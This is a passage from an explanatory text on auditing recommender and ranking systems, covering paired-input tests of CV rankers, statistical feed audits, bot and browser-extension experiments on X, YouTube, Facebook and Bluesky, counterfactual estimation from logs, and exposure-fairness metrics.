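A change in score affects an applicant only if it changes the order. Suppose the first of the employer's 400 applicants scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.84. A name that lowers the first applicant's score by 0.05 leaves the order unchanged. But if the 20th applicant scores 0.742 and the 21st scores 0.741, a name that lowers the 20th applicant's score by just 0.002 moves that application below the cut-off, and the recruiter never opens it.

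In the ManpowerGroup test, average scores changed by less than 0.01, but CVs moved four or five places on average. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that auditors should not check only scores. However, some of the movement may have been unrelated to personal details, because any rewording can slightly change how well a text matches a job description. The study had no second neutral version of each CV to measure this effect. An overseer who adds one can see how far CVs move when nothing relevant has changed.

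The choice of denominator also matters. Eight CVs left the five shortlists and eight others replaced them, which is a flip rate of 3.2% across all 500 CVs. But most of the 500 were nowhere near the top 10. The shortlists had only 50 places, so 16% of the people on them changed.

The team ranked each version only against other CVs of the same version. If the ranker took 0.05 off the score of every applicant with a disability, their order among themselves would stay the same, so only the scores would show the penalty, and none of the measures based on rank would change. In a real vacancy, a disabled applicant competes mostly with people who have no such penalty. A more realistic test for the employer would therefore change one CV, leave the other 399 unchanged, and check whether that applicant crosses the cut-off. Testing applicants ranked between about 10th and 40th would be the most informative,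 since a small change in score is most likely to move them across it.

### Cen and Shah's audit of feeds

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for compliance with rules that require a platform's filtering algorithm to behave similarly for every pair of inputs, *x* and *x*′, in a chosen set. For example, a rule could require similar advertisements for two users who differ only in their sexual orientation. An input is everything the platform uses to build a user's feed, such as their history and contacts, and the users can be invented. Two users' feeds rarely contain the same posts, so an auditor cannot judge similarity just by checking how far one item moved.

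Similarity here depends on how the feeds affect people's decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. If identical people saw two different feeds, the feeds would be similar enough if nobody could confidently tell from those people's decisions that the ranker's inputs differed. The auditor doesn't need to observe any decisions, because the input can influence them only through the feed. If the feeds are statistically indistinguishable, the decisions are too.

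The audit of one pair has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses two inputs and a maximum false-alarm rate ε, such as 5%.
2. The auditor runs the platform's algorithm on both inputs and obtains two feeds of *m* posts each.
3. The auditor chooses a statistical model of the posts and estimates its parameters for each feed, giving θ and θ′.
4. The auditor calculates (θ − θ′)ᵀ *I*(θ) (θ − θ′). Here *I*(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one post reveals about the parameters.
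5. The platform fails if the result is at least (2/*m*) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε), where *r* is the number of parameters. The second factor is the value that a chi-squared variable with *r* degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε.

The threshold allows for the small differences that arise by chance between two feeds from the same source. These differences shrink as the feeds get longer, so the threshold falls as *m* rises. The 2 is there because both estimates contain chance error.

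Suppose the auditor cares only about the share of posts on one topic, which is 30% in one feed and 40% in the other. For a share *p*, the Fisher information is 1 ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)), so the statistic is

0.1² ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.048.

With one parameter and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-squared value is 3.84. For feeds of 200 posts, the threshold is 2 × 3.84 ÷ 200 = 0.038, and the platform fails. The threshold rises to 0.077 if the feeds have only 100 posts, and the same ten-point difference passes.

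A pass is therefore weak evidence when the feeds are short. If the algorithm's underlying shares were 30% and 40%, pairs of 100-post feeds would fail the test only about 35% of the time, and pairs of 200-post feeds about 58%. To catch the difference 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 340 posts per feed, slightly more than one day's posts in the example where users see 300 a day.

### What the theorem assumes

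Cen and Shah prove that the chance of wrongly failing a platform is at most ε as the number of posts grows without limit. When the distribution of posts has a single parameter, no other unbiased test would catch more violations. The proof assumes that the posts in each feed are independent draws from one distribution, which belongs to a regular exponential family, a broad class that covers simple proportions and normal distributions. The paper reports no experiments.

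Posts in a real feed are not independent. If one news story brings in 20 similar posts, they carry much less information than 20 separate draws, and the auditor will raise too many false alarms. Rules that spread out topics or authors have the opposite effect. They make feeds more regular than independent draws would be, so the auditor is more likely to miss real differences.

The independence assumption also means the test ignores order. Two feeds with the same 200 posts in opposite orders produce identical estimates and pass, although users who stop after 20 posts would see entirely different posts. An auditor of rankings would have to compare only the top posts or use exposure as the outcome.

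A platform can also pass without bringing the two feeds' averages closer together. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, the platform keeps the average slant of each feed but widens the range of views in both, which lowers the Fisher information and the statistic. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because it gives platforms a reason to show users more varied content. But a regulator who wanted the two groups to receive the same average slant would not get it.

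### Many pairs and changing feeds

The more pairs an auditor tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With 100 independent pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a platform that treated every pair alike would almost certainly fail at least once. Cen and Shah let the auditor tolerate a certain share of failures. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the test to compare a user's feed with a baseline feed, and caps the false-alarm rate for each of *n* inputs at 1/*n*. At that cap, the auditor should still expect about one false alarm in total. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm to 5% across 100 inputs requires a rate of 0.05% for each. A difference between 30% and 40% would then fail the test only in feeds of about 510 posts or more, instead of about 160 at a 5% rate.

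The 2023 version also corrects an asymmetry. The original statistic uses the Fisher information of only one feed, so the result can depend on which feed the auditor puts first. For example, with 170 posts per feed, the threshold is 0.045, and the statistic is 0.048 (a fail) if the 30% feed comes first but 0.042 (a pass) if the 40% feed does. Cen and colleagues calculate the statistic both ways and fail the platform if either result is above the threshold.

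*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) replaces the independent posts with a model in which each post depends on the one before it. For each pair of users, the method compares how likely each kind of content is to follow each other kind, and takes the largest difference. It then averages these differences over all pairs. The platform should pass if the average is below a lower limit and fail if it is above an upper limit. The method guarantees neither result between the two limits. This tolerance is useful because no two real users' feeds behave exactly alike.

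The averaging is harder to defend because it can hide large differences in a few pairs. If 98 of 100 pairs show no difference and two show a difference of 0.5, the average is only 0.01. Huleihel and Refael argue that judging a platform by its most affected user would cause too many false alarms. The method also needs feeds long enough for every kind of content to appear many times, so one rare topic can greatly lengthen the audit.

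### A paired test on X

Cen and Shah assume that the auditor can run the platform's algorithm on any input. Outsiders usually cannot, so they have to create accounts, let each one build up a history, and record what the platform shows it. Each recommendation influences what the account does next, and therefore what it sees later.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, run on X for 24 days in November 2024, around the US presidential election. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. A language model read each post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Within each persona, the accounts had the same instructions, but some showed X a different age,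 gender or location. The team could then compare average feeds between groups of accounts, which is more reliable than comparing two individual accounts because their feeds might differ by chance.

Changing these details had almost no overall effect on measures such as the share of political or toxic posts, but the same change could raise a measure for one persona and lower it for another. About twice as many results for individual personas were statistically significant as chance would predict. This suggests that X responds to these details for some users, but about half of the significant results could be luck, so it is hard to say which users.

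Morosini and colleagues use test accounts run by a language model, which behave more like people than older test accounts that follow a fixed script. They argue that any bias in the model cancels out because the accounts they compare share the same instructions. This protects the comparison, but the results may still not apply to real users. If the model likes posts or follows accounts that a real person with that profile would ignore, the result shows how X treats an unusual kind of user.

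### Rerunning a vendor's hiring models

An auditor with a vendor's cooperation can keep the applicant the same and change the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) did this with pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position scores them on the results. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Applications that score below that, about 42% of the total, are unlikely to reach a person.

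The full data cover more than 3 million applicants, most of whom applied for only one position. Among those who applied for ten, 4% received no recommendation, which is more than chance would predict. To find out whether such people had simply applied for the wrong jobs, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. This was possible because the company had stored the game results and its models always give the same score for the same results.

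If they had applied everywhere, every applicant whose results pymetrics could reproduce would have received at least one recommendation, and the least successful would have received 52. Because nobody applies everywhere, the researchers limited each person to models that had screened other applicants for the same jobs, which left an average of 145. An applicant choosing at random from these would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models had made independent decisions, ten would have been enough.

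No single employer could have discovered this from its own shortlists. However, the study has no data on how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

The rerun was fairly simple because each score depended only on one applicant and a fixed threshold. To repeat a ranking of 400 applicants, the employer would need all 400 applications and the exact version of the ranker. Even at pymetrics, results were available for only 939 of the 1,000 people because the company's systems had changed. Logs alone are therefore not enough to repeat a ranking if the provider has replaced the model.

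### Proxies

A ranker can treat groups differently without seeing a name or a stated characteristic, because other details act as proxies for group membership. For example, Amazon's internal recruiting tool learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". A test that changed only the name on a CV from a man's to a woman's would not have revealed this.

The pymetrics models did not receive applicants' names, so they could not be tested by changing a name. Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. A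 paired-input test cannot replace comparing the results of real groups in this way.

Cen and Shah suggest changing the proxies along with the characteristic, but do not specify how to construct such pairs. An auditor who changes a CV's name, clubs, previous jobs and career breaks will catch more proxies, but the two applicants may no longer be equally qualified. The auditor can address this by using a series of pairs, changing only the name in the first, the name and clubs in the second, and the name, clubs and a career break in the third. If the applicant's position drops only in the third pair, the employer knows that the career break caused the drop and can consider whether it is a fair reason to rank someone lower.

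The test on X has a similar limit. Real 55-year-olds probably use the service differently from 25-year-olds, and X responds to that behaviour. Morosini and colleagues kept behaviour constant, so they measured only how X responds to the stated details. Their results do not show that older and younger people see similar feeds.

### Unrealistic pairs and the choice of pairs

A pair is misleading if the change also alters something relevant. A language model that adds a disability to a CV might also make the applicant sound less experienced. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by measuring the change in the ranker's own score for how well the CV matches the job, but a large change could mean either that the language model damaged the CV or that the ranker is biased. People who don't know the purpose of the test could instead compare the qualifications in each pair. The team recommends human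 review, and using one family of models to write the CVs and another to score them. An employer could also start from real applications for past vacancies and change one detail by hand.

The choice of pairs determines what the test measures. *PersonaAct* (2026), an audit method for short-video services, reverses a simulated user's behaviour instead of changing a personal detail, then measures how much the mix of topics changes. This tests whether users can get out of a narrow feed by acting differently, but not whether the service treats women and men differently.

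An auditor can also get a reassuring result by choosing pairs on which the ranker works well, or by averaging opposite effects, as in the pooled results from X. Choosing the pairs and subgroups before the test makes this harder.

### Platforms that recognise a test

A platform that can identify test accounts could treat them better than other accounts. New accounts with few contacts and steady habits are probably not hard to spot. Huleihel and Refael warn that a platform could comply only while someone is testing it, and propose monitoring over a longer period. Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run their audit on itself beforehand and be certain of passing for a given set of inputs. This is convenient for companies, but a dishonest one could adjust its algorithm for those inputs alone. An auditor should therefore keep the input pairs secret and replace them regularly.

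A regulator or an overseer inside the company could also test the ranker without test accounts, by taking a random sample of real requests, changing one detail in a copy of each, and running both versions through the current ranker. Real users would never see the altered lists, and the platform would have no artificial accounts to recognise. But the company would still control the system that reruns the requests, and could use a different ranker there. Comparing the unaltered reruns with what a panel of volunteers actually saw would help auditors detect this.

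## Comparing a feed with what another rule would have shown

A paired-input test changes something about the user but keeps the ranking rule the same, so it can't show whether the rule fills everyone's feed with quarrels. To check that, an overseer has to compare a user's feed with what the same user would have seen under a *reference ranking*, an alternative order such as newest first. If the user sees 30 angry posts a day, the overseer can tell whether the rule raises or lowers that number only by knowing whether the user would have seen 20 or 40 under the reference ranking.

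### Choosing the reference ranking

This kind of audit can find only differences between two rules, so the choice of reference largely determines what it can find.

| Reference ranking | What a difference shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first, from accounts the user follows | What the ranker adds to the user's own choice of accounts | The ranker's earlier influence on that choice |
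| The same posts in random order | The effect of the ordering | Faults in how the system gathered the posts |
| The posts users say they want | Where users' clicks and wishes differ | Harmful posts that users want |
| Last month's model | The effect of recent changes | Faults that both models share |

Cen and colleagues favour a reference based on each user's own choices, such as a newest-first feed. They argue that American free-speech law makes it very hard for a government to define acceptable content, but that a rule requiring feeds to stay close to what users chose would avoid this problem. They accept the main drawback, which is that if someone follows conspiracy theorists, the reference will contain conspiracy theories and a platform can comply by showing them.

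A newest-first feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post often. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that news organisations accounted for 27% of posts in newest-first feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones. An overseer cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the ranker pushes news down or newest-first order favours newsrooms because they post all day.

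### Estimating from logs

A company already has logs of what it showed and what users did next, but simply counting clicks on recommendations is misleading, as *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains. Someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for one anyway. Recommenders accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity by such counts, which probably overstate their effect.

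*Inverse-propensity estimation* gives a better answer if the system made some of its choices at random and recorded the probabilities. It estimates the average outcome under another rule as

estimate = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ(*r* × *q* ÷ *p*).

For each of *n* logged showings, *r* is the outcome, such as 1 for a complaint and 0 for none. The current rule had probability *p* of choosing what that user was shown, and the other rule would have had probability *q* of choosing the same thing. Dividing by *p* corrects for unequal chances, as in Pinterest's sampling.

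Suppose a feed puts either a quarrelsome post or a calm one at the top. The current rule picks the quarrelsome post 80% of the time, and the overseer wants to know what would happen under a different rule that picked the calm one 90% of the time. The log covers 1,000 showings.

| Top post | Showings | Complaints | *p* | *q* | Weight (*q* ÷ *p*) | Weighted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
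| Quarrelsome | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 10 |
| Calm | 200 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 18 |

The actual complaint rate was 8.4%. The estimated rate under the other rule is 2.8%, and no user had to see the new feed. But most of that estimate comes from four complaints. If there had been eight such complaints, the estimate would have been 4.6%.

The method fails without randomness. If the current rule had always put the quarrelsome post on top, the log would contain nothing about how people react to the calm one. The company also has to record the probabilities when it shows the posts, because they usually differ between users and may be impossible to work out after the model is retrained. A ranker might show the calm post mainly to people who rarely complain, and an overseer who assumed a probability of 0.2 for everyone would overrate that post.

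Long lists are much harder because ten posts can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. If a feed shuffled ten posts at random for each of its 10 million users, only about three users would see the exact order that the other rule would have chosen, and each of them would count 3.6 million times in the estimate. Engineers can avoid this problem by assuming that each position contributes separately to the outcome, so that they need to match only one post and one position at a time. That assumption is wrong when posts affect each other, as when ten posts about the same murder are far more distressing together than one.

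The employer with 400 applications could add randomness near the cut-off, where it would do little harm. The ranker would fill the first 14 places as usual and draw the last six at random from the applicants ranked 15th to 26th, recording that each had a one-half chance of being shown. After several hundred vacancies, the employer would know whether recruiters invite applicants ranked 15th to 20th more often than those ranked 21st to 26th. If they don't, the exact position of the cut-off is arbitrary. The employer would still learn nothing about applicants ranked below 26th, because recruiters would not see them.

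### Automated accounts on YouTube

People without access to a platform's logs can use automated accounts that follow its recommendations or ignore them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this with the viewing histories of real people from a US panel. They selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, of which 93 included some videos from far-right channels and 32 were almost entirely centrist.

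For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next. Another always watched the top sidebar recommendation. A third chose at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations, and the fourth chose at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The accounts with centrist histories watched similarly partisan videos whether they followed recommendations or copied the real person. Those with far-right histories watched less partisan videos when they followed recommendations. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points. The standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between videos) is 0.08 on this scale, so thirty such videos would correspond to a gap of roughly one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues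 conclude that YouTube's recommender, at least since the company changed it in 2019, has if anything a moderating influence.

The choice of reference weakens that conclusion. The real people could see YouTube's recommendations while they watched, and presumably clicked on some. The study therefore shows that following recommendations blindly leads to milder videos than these people chose with the recommendations available. It does not compare YouTube with and without a recommender. If a homepage offered 14 mild videos and one extreme one, an account choosing at random would usually get a mild one, but a person looking for the extreme one would find it.

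In a second experiment, accounts with far-right histories switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. An overseer could use this design to check how quickly a system stops recommending a kind of content that users no longer want. However, the accounts watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to someone who changes habits slowly.

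### Trials of newest-first feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users newest-first feeds instead of their usual ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both services, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

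The result is harder to interpret than it first seemed, because Facebook was also changing its ordinary feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the time, then, the study compared newest first with a feed that limited misinformation more than usual. According to UCD, the Irish university where one of these critics works, they also warned that a company that knows about a study in advance could change its algorithm to improve its image, without having to announce the change. An audit should therefore record which version of each rule is in use throughout.

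Other findings from the same collaboration are still appearing. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a July 2026 finding that removing posts from sources that repeatedly publish falsehoods did not measurably change users' beliefs. The commentator, who studies misinformation, fears that platforms will use the result to clear themselves of blame.

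Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a newest-first feed without changing any user's feed. In February 2023 they collected the first ten ranked posts for each of 806 users, and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts in mixed order. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Users also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about that side (0.17).

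Users slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. An overseer who looked only at clicks, or only at the overall rating, would have missed the lower rating for political posts.

Milli and colleagues also built a reference from what users said they wanted, by taking each user's ten favourites from the roughly 20 posts. These lists contained less anger and hostility than the ranker's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility was in hostility towards the user's own side. An overseer using this reference would conclude that Twitter showed people too many insults to their own party and about the right number to the other. However, the pool was very small and half of it came from the engagement ranker, so users had few civil posts from the other side to choose from.

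### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The newest-first trials on Meta's platforms switched an algorithm off for people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues ran a trial on X in the summer of 2023 that switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants changed feeds and others kept the one they already used. The table gives the effect of changing feeds, in percentage points.

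| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off were. The switching-off group was three times as large, so a lack of participants does not explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other one.

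Gauthier and colleagues think that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was switched off. People who had moved to the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their *newest-first* feed than people who had never moved. A newest-first feed used for comparison can therefore contain the influence the overseer is trying to measure. For someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years, comparing the two feeds would probably understate the algorithm's effect.

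Another possible explanation is that people who choose a non-default feed react differently to an algorithm. Before the study, only 24% of participants used the newest-first feed, which was not the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar details did not remove the difference, but nobody could adjust for personality. Compliance was also mostly self-reported, and about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed.

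### Re-ranking particular posts

Switching a feed to newest-first order changes many things at once, and the effects can cancel out. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook users whose feeds were switched saw less uncivil content but more political content. Other experiments move only the posts suspected of causing a problem and leave most of the feed alone.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reports an experiment on 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and marked a post as hostile if it contained at least four. After three days without changes, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's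 feeds for a week, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. They added about 11 hostile posts a day to another group's feeds, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the other party rose by 2.1 points in the first group and fell by 2.5 in the second. The 95% ranges were wide, at 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The changes to the feed had no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

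Piccardi and colleagues note that their trial warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by as much as Americans' feelings had cooled over about three years. This comparison makes the result look a little better than it is, because the national change has lasted, while they surveyed people the day after the trial ended. Even so, the experiment found an effect on hostility, which the trials of newest-first feeds had not, probably because the researchers changed only the kind of content they suspected of increasing hostility.

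### Experiments published in 2026

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rules on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the same election. Their 9,386 participants used the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of these rules:

- move up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning;
- do the same, and also move down insults and outrage;
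- replace political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replace them with posts likely to interest both parties;
- add news from 95 credible sources.

Averaged over all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and a broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes at the 5% level. If the outcomes were independent, at least one would appear significant by chance about 40% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect with a different sample.

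The rules also had drawbacks. The news rule reduced hostility the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also lowered participants' ratings of their experience by 0.068. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Changes in use this small are unlikely to ruin a company's business, though the company might reasonably worry about the lower ratings.

The social media service Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 of its users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a feed designed to maximise engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first.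 Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

The third feed limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. It reduced outrage compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers wrote the engagement feed themselves, so the experiment tests the general approach rather than the ranker of any large platform.

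### A standing comparison group

An overseer inside a company can run such comparisons all the time. Cooper and Chapman explain that many platforms already have a *holdout group*, users who do not receive the company's design changes. They recommend keeping these groups for long periods and measuring harm and satisfaction as well as engagement. They would also like platforms to include the combined results in their official risk assessments.

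The group can be a small part of a large service. If everyone else serves as the comparison, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations is about

7.85 ÷ *d*².

To detect an effect of 0.03, about the size that Stray and colleagues found, the holdout group needs 8,700 people. If only one in ten answers the company's surveys, it needs 87,000, still less than 1% of a service with 10 million users. Detecting rare harms takes far more people, about 196,000 if a harm affects 0.12% of other users but only 0.10% of the holdout group.

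A holdout group kept on an old model becomes a worse reference over time. If the company stops retraining that model, it will fall behind new topics and slang, and the current ranker will look better by comparison, whatever its faults. A second group that sees the newest posts first would avoid this, since that rule needs no training. The company should also move people out of either group quickly if the change it is withholding from them turns out to prevent serious harm.

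An employer has too few applicants to keep a permanent comparison group, but it can vary the ranking rule between vacancies. Jobindex left recruiters to choose whether to use its ranked list. If it had instead offered the list for a random half of jobs, the difference in the balance of women and men between the two halves would have shown the list's effect.

### Browser extensions

Outsiders can change a feed on the user's own computer. Without needing X's cooperation, Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted the posts X sent, had a language model score them, and displayed them in a new order. This delayed the feed by about three seconds when a user first opened it, including for users in the control groups. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

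A browser extension can rearrange only what the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues could not search X for more hostile posts, so they took them from other participants' feeds. An outsider therefore cannot test a different way of gathering candidate posts, the stage where a ranker leaves many out. These extensions also work only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on phones.

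Recruiting participants is also difficult. On one of the two survey sites that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people started the screening and 1,753 installed the extension. People who agree to this monitoring may not be typical users. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) adds that extensions take skill and money to build, and that platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access to data.

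A cheaper option is to record feeds without altering them. Gauthier and colleagues paid several hundred participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds on X. A regulator or newspaper could do this regularly with a panel of volunteers, as long as the platform still offers a newest-first feed for comparison.

### Slow effects and adaptation

One objection to all these trials is that a week or even six months may not show what ten years of a feed does to someone. Stray and colleagues reply that users generally adjust to a change of ranking within about three months, so their trial probably captured the settled effect. This is reasonable for habits such as time spent on a feed, but less so for political views, which may take years to form.

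The experiment on X suggests a way to improve such trials. If the algorithm mainly affects whom people follow, switching it off for long-standing users comes too late. A company could instead randomly assign some *new* users to the reference ranking from their first day, before the ranker has influenced their choices, and compare them with other new users for several years. This would cost a company little, though few outsiders could afford it.

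Authors are harder to allow for because they adapt to whatever a ranker rewards. A trial that changes the feeds of 9,000 people gives them no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their trial, because politicians and journalists would write more constructively if that brought them readers, and less hostile users would share less hostile posts. They may be right, but their experiment could not test this. Authors might also learn to imitate a compassionate tone while being as divisive as before.

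To measure how authors adapt, a platform would have to change the rule for whole communities, such as all users in some countries but not in others. Authors who write mainly for readers in the affected countries would have a reason to adapt. But the platform would be comparing perhaps 20 countries instead of 10 million users, so it could detect only large effects, and an election in one country could easily hide the result.

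## Measuring exposure

Trials of alternative feeds mostly measure how a ranking affects its readers. A ranking also affects the people and items in it, because those near the top get most of the attention. Exposure metrics quantify this effect. An overseer can use them to check whether a marketplace gives new sellers less attention than their offers merit, or whether a recruitment site ranks women below equally suitable men.

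### Adding up position weights

To calculate exposure, an overseer gives each position a weight that stands for the attention it attracts, then adds up an item's weights over all the lists shown:

exposure of an item = Σ *w*(its position in each list).

A common choice of weight is *w*(*r*) = 1 ÷ log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is the position. The first four positions then have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43.

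Suppose a recruitment site shows many employers the same four candidates, ranked by their estimated chances of suiting the job, which are 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. The top two belong to group X and the other two to group Y. If the four positions receive exposure of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, X gets a total of 1.63 on each list and Y gets 0.93. Y therefore has 57% of X's exposure, although its average score is 97% of X's.

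If the site alternates this order with one that puts Y's candidates in the top two places, each group's exposure averages 1.28 per list. But each list still gives one group only 57% of the other's exposure. An overseer who saw only one list could not tell that the site had fixed the problem, because exposure evens out only across multiple lists.

The overseer also has to add up X's and Y's exposure across the orders before dividing. Y's exposure divided by X's is 0.57 in one order and 1.75 in the other. Those ratios average 1.16, which makes Y wrongly appear to be ahead. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) shows the same error with two candidates in random order. The ratio averages about 1.11 instead of 1, while the *difference* in exposure correctly averages zero.

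### Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure is the simplest condition a ranking might have to meet, but it ignores how suitable the candidates are. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, also propose making exposure proportional to merit:

exposure of X ÷ merit of X = exposure of Y ÷ merit of Y.

Merit here is the chance that an employer finds a candidate relevant, and both merit and exposure are averaged over the members of each group. In the four-candidate example, X should get 1.03 times Y's exposure. The site can do this by putting X on top 52% of the time.

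Singh and Joachims use a similar example with six software engineers. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but Singh and Joachims write that the women get 30% less exposure. With the weights in the paper, the women get 45% less. The 30% is probably the absolute difference between the two groups' average exposure, 0.71 and 0.39.

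Equalising the two groups' exposure in a version of this example lowers the usual score for ranking quality by only 0.4%. But unlike the proportional condition, equal exposure would produce the same mix of women and men even if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so about half the places would go to people whom almost no employer wanted.

The condition can't always be met exactly, however. With four places, the weights run only from 1 down to 0.43, so nobody can have more than 2.3 times anyone else's exposure. A candidate nine times as suitable as another will always get less exposure than the condition requires.

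### Equity over a series of rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the proportional condition to individuals and add up the results over time. Each person's total attention, divided by their total relevance, should come out the same. A single ranking is unlikely to achieve this, since two equally relevant people cannot share a place. The measure of unfairness is

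Σ |*A* − *R*|,

where *A* is a person's accumulated attention and *R* their accumulated relevance, both on the same scale.

Their method re-orders each new list to keep this total low. After one list in the original order, the fourth candidate is owed the most attention and would go first in the next list if quality allowed. The operator sets a minimum quality for each list to stop the method from putting unsuitable people on top to make up for earlier neglect. On Biega and colleagues' quality measure, the order with Y's pair on top scores 99.1% of the original, so a minimum of 99% would allow it but 99.5% would not. At 100%, the method can only swap people with equal scores.

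One drawback is that a system can make up for missing attention in the wrong search. A plumber who got too little attention in searches for boiler repairs might get the rest by appearing near the top when people search for bathroom tilers.

### Expected exposure under randomised rankings

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, avoid this by measuring each search separately. Their condition is that no item should get more or less exposure on average than another item of the same relevance. The ranker draws an order at random each time, and an item's expected exposure is

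Σ (chance of each position × weight of that position).

A fixed order always breaks the condition when several items are equally relevant, because one of them has to come first every time.

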